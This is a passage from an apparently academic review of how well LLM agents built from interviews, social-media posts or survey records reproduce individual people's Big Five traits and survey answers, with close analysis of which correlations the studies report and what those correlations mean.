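The design doesn't need real people when it is used to check instruction-following. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses 50 invented personas whose Big Five targets correlate with one another as human traits do. For each trait, it measures the correlation across personas between the target and the score recovered from the model's answers, first with instructions to answer honestly and then with instructions to make a good impression, to see whether the order of the personas stays the same. The researchers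 set the targets, so they know the right score for every persona. Because the personas are invented, a high correlation is not evidence that the model resembles a real person.

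## Agents built from interviews, personal writing and background descriptions

An agent given someone's life story has no trait scores to copy, so it has to infer from what the person said about school, work or family how they would rate themselves on a statement such as "is talkative". Agreement is harder to reach this way than with a questionnaire in the prompt, but it is stronger evidence that the agent reproduces the person's traits. The best-known result for such agents is a Big Five profile correlation of 0.78. The across-person correlations for the same agents average only 0.48.

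### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

Both figures come from *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The paper first appeared in November 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and was retitled in an April 2026 revision.

An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, using a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project. The script begins with a question about the participant's life story and later covers topics such as race in the United States. The interviewer asked 99 scripted questions and improvised an average of 82 follow-ups, and each participant's answers totaled about 6,500 words. Researchers outside the team had written the script for another purpose, so nobody had tailored the questions to the agents' tests.

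After the interview, participants completed the core of the General Social Survey (a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances), the 44-item Big Five Inventory, five economic games and five experiments. They repeated these two weeks later, which gave the researchers a retest correlation for every measure.

The interview agents in this version ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the agents answered any questions, the model read each transcript four times, in the role of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and wrote up to 20 observations in each role. To answer a question, the agent received the whole transcript and the notes from whichever role seemed most relevant. The model was then instructed to describe the kind of person who would choose each answer, reason about the participant, and predict what they would say.

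For the Big Five, the interview agents' average correlation with the participants was 0.78, and the participants' average correlation with their own earlier answers was 0.95. Park and colleagues report a normalized correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean that an agent matches a person's answers as well as the person does two weeks later. Dividing 0.78 by 0.95 gives 0.82, so the researchers probably calculated a ratio for each person and then averaged the ratios. The normalized figure's standard deviation of 1.88 supports this, because ratios vary that widely when some people's retest correlations are close to zero.

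### What the 0.78 is an average of

The supplement explains the calculation. For each participant, Park and colleagues correlated the agent's five trait scores with the person's five. They then converted each correlation with Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

averaged the results over all participants, and converted the average back to a correlation. The 0.78 is therefore a profile correlation.

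The retest figure of 0.95 is also a profile correlation, so dividing by it compares two measures of the same kind. But even agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalized correlation of 0.61 (0.55 in the 2024 version), so the baseline for comparison is well above zero. The interview agents' 0.80 closes about half of the gap between 0.61 and 1. Agents given only a short paragraph in which participants described themselves reached 0.75, which closes about a third of the gap.

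Fisher's transformation also raises the average, because it stretches out correlations close to 1 and so gives them more weight. The study's standard deviations can be used to estimate by how much. They must refer to the transformed values, because the one reported for the retest correlation is 0.76, which is impossible for numbers between −1 and 1 that average 0.95. If the transformed values are normally distributed, a plain average of the interview agents' correlations would be about 0.65 instead of 0.78. Averaging after the transformation is a respectable practice, but a study that averages the raw correlations will get a lower number from equally good agents.

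A single person's correlation means little when it is based on only five pairs of scores. For the interview agents, the range within one standard deviation of the average is 0.33 to 0.94. With five pairs, chance alone gives Fisher's z a standard deviation of about 1 / √(5 − 3) = 0.71, and the observed value is 0.70. The differences between participants could therefore be almost entirely noise, so they are not good evidence that the agents capture some participants far better than others.

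### The same agents, one trait at a time

The construct-level analysis in the supplement of Park and colleagues gives an across-person correlation for each trait. These are the results for the interview agents:

| Trait | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.68 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.52 |
| Extraversion | 0.45 |
| Openness | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.35 |

The average correlation is 0.48. Correcting for noise in the human scores, with a reliability of 0.80, would raise it to about 0.53. The agents' scores distinguish between people, and do so rather well for neuroticism, considering that the agents were given no personality items. But on average they account for only about a quarter of the variance in people's scores, a much weaker result than "0.80 of retest" suggests.

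Agents may reproduce neuroticism best because people talk about it directly. In an excerpt that Park and colleagues quote, a participant describes "really bad mood swings", years of deep depression in high school and a later diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The neuroticism scale of the Big Five Inventory includes items about being depressed and moody. Few people volunteer as plainly that they find fault with others, an item on the agreeableness scale.

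Park and colleagues do not report how the agents' scores on one trait correlate with people's scores on another, so the study has convergent evidence but no discriminant evidence. The published figures allow only a limited check. Suppose the agents had picked up only how distressed each person seemed and based every trait score on that. If neuroticism correlates −0.30 with extraversion in people, the agents' extraversion scores would then correlate about 0.68 × 0.30 = 0.20 with people's extraversion. The reported value is 0.45, so an impression of distress alone cannot explain it. A broader impression of how well someone comes across could explain it, since Agent B in the invented matrix had convergent correlations of about this size but could barely separate the traits.

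The construct-level results for the General Social Survey show how far accuracy and correlation can diverge. One question was whether respondents would approve of a policeman striking a citizen who had used vulgar and obscene language. The agents gave the participant's answer 94% of the time, as often as participants repeated it when asked again. But the correlation was −0.01, because nearly everyone gives the same answer and the agents could not identify the few who don't. When participants placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, the agents chose the same point only 55% of the time, but the correlation was 0.84.

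Michael Bernstein, one of the study's authors, says in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person but seems to be enough for a sense of their attitudes. His description fits the political result, but the agents did much worse on many other attitudes, with correlations of 0.17 for spending on space exploration and 0.24 for whether most people can be trusted.

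### Which information helps, and by which measure

The 2026 revision left the personality test and the results for interview agents unchanged. It mainly added a full comparison with agents given survey answers, alone or with the interview. These agents received the person's first-round answers, except those on the trait in question, and had to predict the second-round answers.

| What the agent was given | Normalized profile correlation | Average error (points on a 1-to-5 scale) |
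|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.61 | 0.755 |
| Short self-description | 0.75 | 0.737 |
| Interview | 0.80 | 0.665 |
| Survey answers | 0.65 | 0.622 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.77 | 0.621 |

Survey agents have almost the lowest correlation in the table, but their errors are smaller than those of the interview agents. One likely reason is that earlier ratings show how a person uses the scale, such as whether they tend to choose 4s and 5s. This helps an agent match the overall level of the person's scores, which a profile correlation does not measure. In the later version of the study described in the first section, which used a newer model, the gap in correlation between survey and interview agents nearly disappeared. The survey agents' low correlation was therefore probably due to the older model rather than to surveys as a source.

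None of the errors in the table is small. Scores on the Big Five Inventory usually have standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8, according to the norms used in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026). If scores are normally distributed, guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 0.80 times the standard deviation, or 0.48 to 0.64 points. The GPT-4o interview agents had an error of 0.665, slightly worse than guessing the average, if the 1,052 participants' scores varied by the usual amount. As the earlier IQ example showed, errors of this size are compatible with a correlation of 0.48 across people.

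Shortening the interview made little difference. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of the transcript for a subsample of 100 participants, the normalized Big Five correlation was still 0.73. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary of its facts gave 0.70. A fifth of the interview in the person's own words did at least as well as a summary of the whole interview, which may mean that the way people express themselves carries information about their traits. But these are all profile correlations. Across-person correlations for the shortened interviews would show much more clearly what the deleted 80% contributed.

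Interviews also made the agents' accuracy more even across political groups. When agents had only demographic facts, the profile correlation for the Big Five differed by 0.166 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. The difference was 0.063 with interviews and 0.176 with survey answers. A model that has only a label such as "strong Republican" has to rely on a stereotype, which may fit some groups better than others.

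*Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (Petrov and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that background facts are a poor basis for simulating personality. When GPT-4 played invented people from generic descriptions, its answers had roughly human-like statistical properties. When GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 received the demographic profiles of real people, those properties were poor. A short invented description usually includes something about character, which the model has to guess when it is given only age, gender and occupation.

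An alternative is to interview people directly about their personality, as Wang, Zou and colleagues do in *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research*, presented at the 2026 conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They collected 357 transcripts in which people answered 32 open-ended questions, each designed to elicit evidence about particular traits. Agents built from the transcripts produced more human-like variety in their personality data and helped to predict helpful and harmful behaviour at work. Such an interview is more efficient than a life story, but it overlaps more with the personality test, since someone who has described how they behave at parties has already largely answered the extraversion items.

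### Facebook posts

Di Cursi and colleagues tested whether a model given a person's Facebook posts can fill in a personality inventory as that person would. Posts are less like a questionnaire than any interview is, because people don't write them for a researcher. The data come from MyPersonality, a Facebook app whose users took a personality test and could share their posts for research. The researchers kept the 125 users with at least 25 posts, who had written 867 words on average, about an eighth as many as the interview participants spoke.

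GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) received each user's posts and answered the 60 items of the BFI-2, either one per prompt or all at once. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Di Cursi and colleagues note that newer ones might do better.

To find out whether the posts made a difference, the researchers set up several comparisons:

- A random draw from the distribution of scores in a sample of over 130,000 internet users, which they treat as the main baseline.
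- The average score in that sample, given to everyone.
- The midpoint of the scale, 3, given to everyone.
- The model's own answers when it received no posts.

The models often beat the random draw, but a random draw is easy to beat. For openness, for example, the random draw missed by 0.68 points on average, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4 and 0.49 for Gemma when they answered one item at a time. If the random guesses and the true scores come from the same normal distribution, guessing its average every time would reduce the error by a factor of √2, to about 0.48, which is slightly below both models' errors.

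With no posts or other information about the users, Gemma and Llama missed the users' openness by 0.47 points, less than GPT-4's error with the posts. Posts reduced the error in some other cases, most when the model answered all 60 items at once. Llama's error for agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68, and Mistral's for extraversion fell from 1.32 to 0.88.

Even these large improvements may reflect little learning about individual users. An error of 1.33 means that Llama's default answers were far from almost everyone's. Reading any human-written text might have moved its answers to a more ordinary level for all 125 users, which would reduce the average error even if Llama had not learned which users were more agreeable than others. Mistral's error on agreeableness was only 0.54 without any posts.

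The prompts are another reason for doubt, because the two conditions differed in instruction as well as text. The prompt with posts described the model as a "digital twin" and instructed it to answer as their author, while the prompt without posts only instructed it to answer about itself. A fairer control would keep the digital-twin instruction but supply another user's posts, making the experiment a mismatched-person check.

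### Errors at the extremes

Di Cursi and colleagues also divided the users by their true scores into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter. GPT-4's average error for openness was a respectable 0.50, but the error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter.

This is what would happen if GPT-4 rated nearly everyone as very open. The users' median openness was 4.25, with a standard deviation of 0.62. If their scores are roughly normal but capped at 5, an agent that gave every user 4.6 would have errors of about 1.1 for low scorers, 0.4 for middle scorers and 0.3 for high scorers. In that case, the low error for high scorers isn't evidence that the model could identify open people, because it would have described anyone that way.

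The models generally did better in the middle of the distribution than at the ends, and Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that language models have difficulty replicating people with extreme traits. The pattern is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a predictor that shrinks its estimates toward the average to keep its errors small, as Cronbach advised, will also make larger errors for extreme people. In this sample, the least open quarter of users should lie about 0.79 points below the average. Suppose such a predictor's estimates correlate 0.40 with the true scores. Because they follow the true scores imperfectly and are also spread only 0.40 times as widely, they would place these users just 0.40² × 0.79 = 0.13 points below the average and overestimate their openness by 0.66. The more serious problem is that GPT-4's error for these users was 1.1, larger than the 0.79 it would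 have made by giving everyone the average.

The posts most clearly improved GPT-4's answers on agreeableness and Llama's and Mistral's answers on conscientiousness. With the posts, GPT-4 did better than its default answers in more than one part of the distribution, while the gains for Llama and Mistral were less even.

Longer texts did not reliably help either. As GPT-4 received more of each of the six longest texts, its errors sometimes fell, sometimes rose and often stayed flat. Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words. Six people are too few to show how much text an agent needs, but the results suggest that more is not always better.

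In another condition, the models received the user's five true scores instead of posts. This is the circular design described in the previous section, used here to check whether the models could portray a given personality. GPT-4 produced answers that matched the scores across the whole range for extraversion and neuroticism, but did so less consistently for the other three traits. The small models' answers stayed close to the baselines for at least one end of the distribution. Their poor results with posts therefore cannot be due only to difficulty inferring personality from text, because they did not reliably portray a personality even when given the scores.

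The choice of questionnaire may have added to the errors. The BFI-2 came out in 2017, after the app had collected its data, so the users' own scores come from a different inventory. If the two inventories have different averages, even a model that ranked everyone perfectly would show an error. A difference in averages would not affect a correlation, but Di Cursi and colleagues report no correlations. They argue correctly that correlations can be low despite small errors when scores vary little. But an agent that gives everyone a typical score would also produce small errors and a low correlation. The study was meant to detect such agents, and correlating scores across people for each trait would have done so more directly than comparing errors.

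### Trained models that faced the discriminant test

Psychologists used machine learning to infer personality from text well before anyone prompted a language model to do it. Their methods differ from prompting in that the researcher trains a statistical model on the texts and questionnaire scores of many people, so that it predicts the scores from the words, and then tests it on people who were not in the training data. This produces a score for each trait rather than a simulated respondent, but the validity question is the same. These studies also routinely examined discriminant validity.

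*Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) used data from the same Facebook app as Di Cursi and colleagues. The researchers trained their model on 66,732 users and tested it on another 4,824. The model's scores correlated about 0.38 on average with self-reported traits, and the researchers concluded that the scores discriminated adequately between traits. Facebook posts therefore contain information that can be used to tell people apart. The four language models had no such training and much less text, so their poor results don't show that the task is impossible.

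*How Well Can an AI Chatbot Infer Personality?* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the interview design. In the study, 1,444 undergraduates chatted with an AI interviewer for 20 to 30 minutes and completed a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. In the test sample, the trained model's scores had an average convergent correlation of 0.48 with the questionnaire. Its scores on different traits correlated 0.35 with one another, which the researchers described as relatively poor discriminant validity.

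The 0.35 belongs in the matrix's triangle for the machine's scores, where Agent A averaged 0.28 and Agent B 0.85, so the chatbot scores are much closer to Agent A. On average they also pass Campbell and Fiske's comparison within one method, since 0.48 is higher than 0.35, but the margin is narrow enough that some pairs of traits could easily fail. How serious this is depends on how strongly the students' own traits correlated.

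The interview agents of Park and colleagues also reached an average of 0.48. The two samples and questionnaires differ too much for a close comparison, but GPT-4o did about as well without training on anyone's personality scores as a model trained for the purpose, though with a much longer interview. It is unclear whether GPT-4o also separated the traits as well as the trained model did, because neither Park and colleagues nor Di Cursi and colleagues report correlations between different traits or compare their agents with people other than the ones they simulate. Park and colleagues could do both without new data, since they already have five human and five agent scores for every participant.

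### What independent input buys

Interviews and posts remove two sources of agreement between agent and person that made questionnaire-based agents hard to interpret. A transcript contains no ratings, so an agent cannot copy someone's habit of agreeing with statements or choosing the ends of the scale. The transcript also contains no near-duplicates of the test items, unless the person says something equivalent.

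Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and General Social Survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that the interview had effectively already asked. They then looked for answers that participants had given in passing, such as "I don't work because I am disabled", which shows that someone has no job. When they dropped the 100 survey questions most likely to have such an answer in the transcript, the agents' normalized accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Dropping the 100 questions that a model could most often answer by inference lowered it to 0.77. So looking up answers explains some of the agents' accuracy, but not most of it. The analysis covers only the survey. A similar one for the personality items would show how much of the 0.68 for neuroticism comes from people who said that they were anxious or depressed.

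Mood is a smaller problem here. The interview agents were compared with answers that participants gave two weeks after the interview, so a bad mood during the interview should have had little effect on those answers.

The input and the test both still depend on how the person sees themselves. Someone who wrongly believes they are easy-going will say so in an interview and again on the questionnaire, and the agent will score well by repeating the mistake. The correlation between the agent's answers and the person's therefore cannot show whether the agent matches what the person is actually like. Testing that requires other evidence, such as ratings by friends. Facebook posts are better in this respect because they record some of what people do as well as how they describe themselves, although people also choose what to post.

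Correlations are lower when an agent's source material is independent of the test used to evaluate it. Agents given the answers to one Big Five questionnaire reached about 0.90 on another. The interview agents averaged 0.48, the trained chatbot model 0.48 and the trained Facebook model 0.38. Agents that used 20 Big Five answers to predict nine other scales were in the same range, at 0.37 to 0.44. These lower correlations are similar even though the studies used different people, models and tests. On present evidence, an across-person correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 is a realistic expectation for an agent that has to infer a trait and cannot take it directly from the prompt. A reported value far above that is a reason to check which correlation the researchers calculated.

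## Agents that predict new answers from earlier survey records

Survey panels, which question the same people repeatedly, can hold hundreds of answers from each person. The agent receives part of this record and predicts the person's answers to other questions, which are either held back by the researchers or new. The record covers far more than a Big Five questionnaire, and unlike an interview it shows how the person uses rating scales. Even so, the across-person correlations between predicted and actual answers are low, averaging about 0.20 in the largest study and close to zero in some experiments.

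### The Twin-2K-500 panel

Much of this research uses one public dataset, which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Twin-2K-500*. They recruited US adults through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and invited them to four surveys in early 2025. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first survey, 2,058 completed all four, which took almost two and a half hours in total.

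The 500 questions include 14 on demographics, 279 from personality tests, 85 on cognitive ability and 34 on economic preferences. The other 88 come from 16 well-known experiments on human judgment and from a study of which products people would buy at a given price. The researchers kept the answers to these 88 questions out of the prompt and had GPT-4.1 mini predict them from the rest of the record. Participants answered the 88 questions again in the fourth survey, so their own consistency can serve as a benchmark.

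On a yes-or-no question, a prediction scores 1 if it matches the person's answer and 0 if it doesn't. On a numerical question,

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale.

Predicting 6 for someone who answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Averaged over 17 tasks, the twins' accuracy was 71.72%, the participants' own retest accuracy was 81.72%, and random guessing reached 59.17%.

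Toubia and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report that the twins reach about 88% of retest accuracy. By the same calculation, random guessing reaches 72%, so the twins close slightly more than half of the gap between guessing and retest. Even choosing the midpoint every time beats random guessing, with an average accuracy of 0.75 compared with 0.67 if people's answers are spread evenly over a scale. A later reanalysis of the same predictions, covered in the next section, compares them with the average answer instead.

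On some tasks, the twins hardly differed from one another. In one task, every twin but only about 30% of people followed the best strategy, which is to bet on the more likely outcome every time. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried its own risk of death, compared with 4% of twins. Identical answers from the twins still count toward accuracy when they match people's answers, but a correlation across people can be calculated only if the twins' answers vary.

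### Nineteen new studies of the same people

The held-out experiments are famous, so the model may have read about them in training. Peng and colleagues therefore invited the panel back for 19 further studies, many with new material, on topics such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and online privacy. The studies involved 1,784 people and 164 outcomes, and the results later appeared in *Science Advances*. For each person, GPT-4.1 received the full record and answered the same questions. The researchers compared these twins with three simpler sources of predictions:

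| Source of the predictions | Average accuracy | Average across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record adds almost no accuracy beyond the 14 demographic facts, and the difference is not significant. It clearly improves the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variance between people.

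Accuracy and correlation can diverge because accuracy depends on the level of the predictions and correlation on their order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model given only the demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given the full record might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. On the real question about lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

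In the study on privacy, people and their simulated twins ranked advertising practices similarly by how much they violate privacy. But there was almost no correlation between individuals' scores and their twins' scores, so the twins' scores didn't show which people dislike the practices most.

### Correlations that come from the experiment

A model with no information about anyone should have an across-person correlation of zero, but the table shows 0.080 because different people saw different versions of a question in many of the studies. If people and the model both give higher answers to one version, their answers will correlate even though the model has no information about individuals.

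Suppose each version goes to half of the participants, and the difference between versions is 0.6 standard deviations for both people and agents. Each group's average is then 0.3 from the overall average, which adds a shared variance of 0.09 to a variance of 1 within the groups. The correlation is

0.09 / 1.09 = 0.08.

Some of the twins' correlation of 0.197 probably arises in the same way. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* removes this effect by subtracting the average of each experimental condition from both the human and the twin answers. Across 12 comparisons in the original Twin-2K-500 predictions, it finds a median correlation of 0.028, with ten of the 12 below 0.10. The correlation is undefined in one experiment, a choice between lotteries, because all the twins chose the same option. It is treated as zero in the median, which would be 0.031 without it.

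The corrected correlation in the framing experiment described earlier is 0.003. Assuming groups of equal size, the effects of the wording alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.15. The highest of the 12 correlations, 0.260, comes from an experiment in which the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. An agent can therefore predict something about individuals while getting the average effect wrong.

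The same paper calculates how high the correlation must be for twins to save researchers any work. If a study has recruited 90% of its planned participants, twins can make up for the missing 10% only if the squared correlation exceeds 0.10, which requires a correlation above 0.32. None of the 12 experiments has a correlation that high.

Many of these experiments have little obvious connection to the participants' records. The researchers therefore added a more favourable test, to which a person's party is directly relevant. In it, 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and estimated how the other side would rate them. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.222 within the relevant groups, and three others were close to 0.19. These are clearly higher than 0.028, but still too low for predicted answers to replace a tenth of the sample.

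### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins misrepresent people. They call the first "insufficient individuation" because the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information (average distance 0.175 on a 0-to-1 scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). This is a serious fault in a simulated population but less clearly one in predictions about individuals, because by Cronbach's rule, predictions that correlate 0.20 with the truth should have only a fifth of its spread.

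The second distortion is stereotyping. The twins' answers were even closer to those of the model given only demographic facts, at a distance of 0.132. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering like an average woman rather than an individual one. The improvement in correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 shows that the twins used some of the other information, but not much.

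The third, representation bias, is that the twins were more accurate for some groups than others, specifically people with more education and higher incomes, and people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They may have been more accurate for moderates partly because a cautious answer near the middle of the scale will fit people who are near the middle, an artefact that Cronbach noticed in human judges.

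The last two distortions are ideological bias and hyper-rationality. The twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts, and less bothered by hiring algorithms and online targeting. They also answered factual questions almost perfectly and chose the rational answer more often. A uniform bias would leave the across-person correlation unchanged, but when almost every twin knows the right answer, the twins no longer differ in knowledge as people do. Similarly, almost all the twins said their father had finished only high school, which leaves hardly any variation to correlate with the real answers.

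### What the records can predict

Low correlations could mean that the language model uses the record badly or that the record contains little information about the new questions. To find out, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, to predict each outcome from the same records. Unlike the twins, XGBoost learned from real answers to the outcome in question, from up to 650 participants, but its average correlation stayed below 0.29.

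This makes the twins' result look better. Without access to anyone's answer to the new question, they matched an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people. It also suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the records, or from how unpredictable people's answers are. But 0.29 isn't a strict upper limit, because 650 people is a small training set for a record of 500 questions and more data might raise it.

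Changing the model did not help much. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the panel's data. The highest correlation was 0.232, from the original GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero. Newer models are much more capable, but they would have to work from the same records.

### Predicting Big Five answers from other answers

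Zhang and Ma first repeated the original Twin-2K-500 evaluation with six other models, whose accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. They also calculated item-level correlations across people, which were mostly below 0.30 and, in about half of the tasks, no higher than random answers could produce. The profile correlations were medium to large and well above chance. Agents can achieve this combination of results by giving typical answers.

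Four models then predicted the Twin-2K-500 participants' answers to the 44-item Big Five Inventory from seven versions of each person's survey record. Some versions contained only demographic facts, only the judgment experiments, or both. The fullest version added all the other psychological measures, and the rest included measures selected by how strongly they correlate with the Big Five in people. A second study used the same approach with a different inventory, with 60 items, and 702 people from COVID-Dynamic, a US panel that began in April 2020.

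The full record gave the best results in both studies. In the Twin-2K-500 data, the measures that correlate above 0.50 with the Big Five did nearly as well and occasionally better. Demographic facts alone and the experiments alone produced lower item-level correlations and lower correlations between trait scores after correction for unreliability in both the human and the agent scores. Agents given a small amount of relevant information therefore did better than agents given a large amount of irrelevant information. In the COVID-Dynamic data, people's short descriptions of their memories of the pandemic gave the worst results.

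The most relevant measures, however, also overlap most with the test. Among the Twin-2K-500 participants, neuroticism correlates 0.62 with a depression scale, and openness correlates 0.62 with need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. The panel also includes a second conscientiousness scale. Some of the gain from relevant input may therefore be circular, because the agents are given the person's own results on questionnaires that overlap with the test.

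Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the agents' answers afterwards. They used real answers from some participants to estimate the agents' typical errors and tested the correction on the others. One version allowed the error to depend on the item and on the agent's original answer, which amounts to

corrected answer = (1 − b) × agent's answer − aᵢ,

where aᵢ differs from item to item and b is the same for all. For any one item, this moves and rescales everyone's answers in the same way. As long as b is below 1, the order of the people stays the same, and so does the across-person correlation. Yet the profile correlations improved. This shows how a researcher can make agents look more like their own people without learning anything new about who differs from whom.

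Another of their measures, the slope of the agent's error against the human answer, needs similar care. If the agents' answers have standard deviation s_a, the people's have s_h, and the two correlate r, then

slope = r × s_a / s_h − 1.

The slopes were negative in both studies, meaning that the agents' answers were too low for high scorers and too high for low scorers. But any imperfect predictor will have a negative slope if its predictions are spread no more widely than the human scores. If the predictions correlate with the human scores at r = 0.40 and have the spread Cronbach recommended, 0.40 times the human spread, the slope is −0.84. Widening the spread to the human level brings the slope closer to zero, at −0.60, but makes the predictions less accurate.

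### Relations between traits and other scales

Zhang and Ma tested whether the agents' Big Five scores mean the same as people's. They correlated each trait with other psychological scales twice, once using the people's trait scores and once using the agents', and compared the two sets of correlations. If depression correlates much more strongly with neuroticism than with openness in people, it should do so in the agents too. The two sets were most alike when the agents had the full record or its most relevant parts.

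The agents filled in only the Big Five inventory, so the scores on the other scales appear to be the people's own. If so, this test is more demanding than the structural comparison by Liu and colleagues, because each agent has to resemble its own person to some extent. Shuffling the agents among the people would destroy the correlations.

The full record complicates this because it includes the person's answers on those other scales. Suppose the agents' neuroticism scores correlate 0.75 with people's neuroticism. If the agents' errors were unrelated to depression, their neuroticism scores would correlate 0.75 × 0.62 = 0.47 with people's depression scores. An agent that uses the depression answers to estimate neuroticism will have a higher correlation. Even the best linear prediction from a record that includes those answers would reach 0.62 / 0.75 = 0.83. The human correlation of 0.62 falls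 between these two values, so an agent that matches it hasn't been shown to measure the same thing as people's neuroticism scores.

### Whether the items carry equal weight

Two sets of trait scores can agree even if they mainly reflect different items. Ines's high openness score might mainly reflect her answers about imagination, while her agent's reflects its answers about art. Psychologists check for this by testing measurement invariance. They test whether the items form the same groups in both sets of answers, and then whether each item's loading, or how closely it is tied to its group, is the same in both.

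Zhang and Ma use a version of this test that treats the items as a network. Two items are linked if their answers are still correlated after accounting for the other items, and an item's loading is the total strength of its links within its group. They repeatedly shuffle the "human" and "agent" labels and recalculate the difference in loadings to see whether the original difference could be due to chance. They do not test the strictest forms of invariance, which also require equal averages and error variances, because the narrow spread of the agents' answers would make those tests fail almost automatically.

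In the Twin-2K-500 data, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five expected groups of items with all seven inputs, gpt-oss-120b with four, DeepSeek V4 Flash with three and Qwen 3.5 Plus with one. However, the loadings were not equal in any comparison between people and agents. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, often stronger in the agents. The differences recurred most in neuroticism and openness.

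The COVID-Dynamic results look better, with significant differences for fewer than half of the items. But that sample is only about a third as large as the Twin-2K-500 panel, so a difference of the same size is less likely to be significant. The participants' own answers also did not form five clean groups, and the researchers had to remove items before comparing loadings, so the test covers only part of the inventory.

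Bai and colleagues' objection that human samples often fail strict structural tests also applies here. The number of failed items would be easier to interpret alongside results from the same test on two groups of people. Still, the stronger loadings match the overly tidy factors in agents that received questionnaire results. Because of these loadings, a researcher who uses the agents' trait scores in a regression may get a result that does not hold for people.

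### Why the correlations differ so much

Most of the across-person correlations in this section are below 0.30, while the interview agents averaged 0.48 on the Big Five. Much of the difference may come from comparing single answers with whole scales. Single answers are very noisy, and averaging several items cancels some of the noise.

The invented extraversion scale from the second section can show how much this matters. It has eight items, which correlate 0.33 with one another in people and 0.70 in agents. Suppose each human item correlates 0.25 with each agent item. Averaging eight items reduces the variance of the human scores to 0.42 of a single item's and that of the agent scores to 0.74, so the correlation between the scale scores is

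0.25 / √(0.42 × 0.74) = 0.45.

The same agents can therefore have an item-level correlation of 0.25 and a scale-level correlation of 0.45, so correlations are comparable only when they are for the same kind of score. By the same calculation, an item-level correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.36 at the scale level.

How well an agent predicts answers also depends on the subject of the questions. A Big Five score summarises lasting tendencies that show up throughout a person's record, while a reaction to one news headline may depend on things missing from the record. Across the 164 outcomes in Peng and colleagues' study, correlations were higher for questions about personality, cognitive skills and technology use than for political questions and questions on which one answer makes a person look good. Correlations tend to be lowest for experiments once researchers remove the condition averages, because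 they are designed to measure how a change in wording affects everyone.

Stojanov varied the input while keeping the questions the same. GPT-4o played 177 people on 91 psychological constructs, using either demographic facts alone or those facts plus Big Five scores. Without the scores, the personas varied too little from one another. Adding the scores greatly reduced this shortfall, but it made the personas only a little more like the people they represented, with the modest improvement in correlations mentioned earlier. The typical error fell mainly when Stojanov averaged several runs of each persona, which suggests that some of the extra variation was random.

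### Whether the agents keep different things apart

Most of these studies focus on convergent correlations, so the discriminant evidence is indirect. It comes largely from comparing how people's answers to different questions relate to one another with how their agents' answers do.

Peng and colleagues examined several such relations. Among both people and twins, a scale measuring a preference for owning little predicted a taste for sparsely furnished apartments, and scores on a creativity test predicted the creativity of the ideas they produced. Conservatives in both groups were less supportive of regulating fees and surcharges, but this link was stronger among the twins than among people, and liberal participants' twins were especially supportive of regulation. These comparisons do not match each twin to its own person, so the twins could have reproduced even the first two relations from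 general knowledge of which answers go together.

*Synthetic Personas Distort the Structure of Human Belief Systems* reports a similar exaggeration in several models' personas, comparing their answers with human answers to the General Social Survey. The personas' opinions were much more strongly correlated with one another than people's were. More of the variation fell along a single main dimension, and some of the finer structure was missing. Holding background traits constant weakened the correlations far more in the personas than in people, which suggests that the models were deriving many opinions from the same few facts.

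An agent that derives its answers entirely from the political ideology in its prompt can have a convergent correlation as high as many of those in this section. If ideology correlates 0.20 with support for fee regulation in people, the agent's answers about fee regulation will also correlate 0.20 with theirs. But the agent would derive its answers about taxes and healthcare from ideology too, so it could not represent a conservative who dislikes taxes but wants fees regulated.

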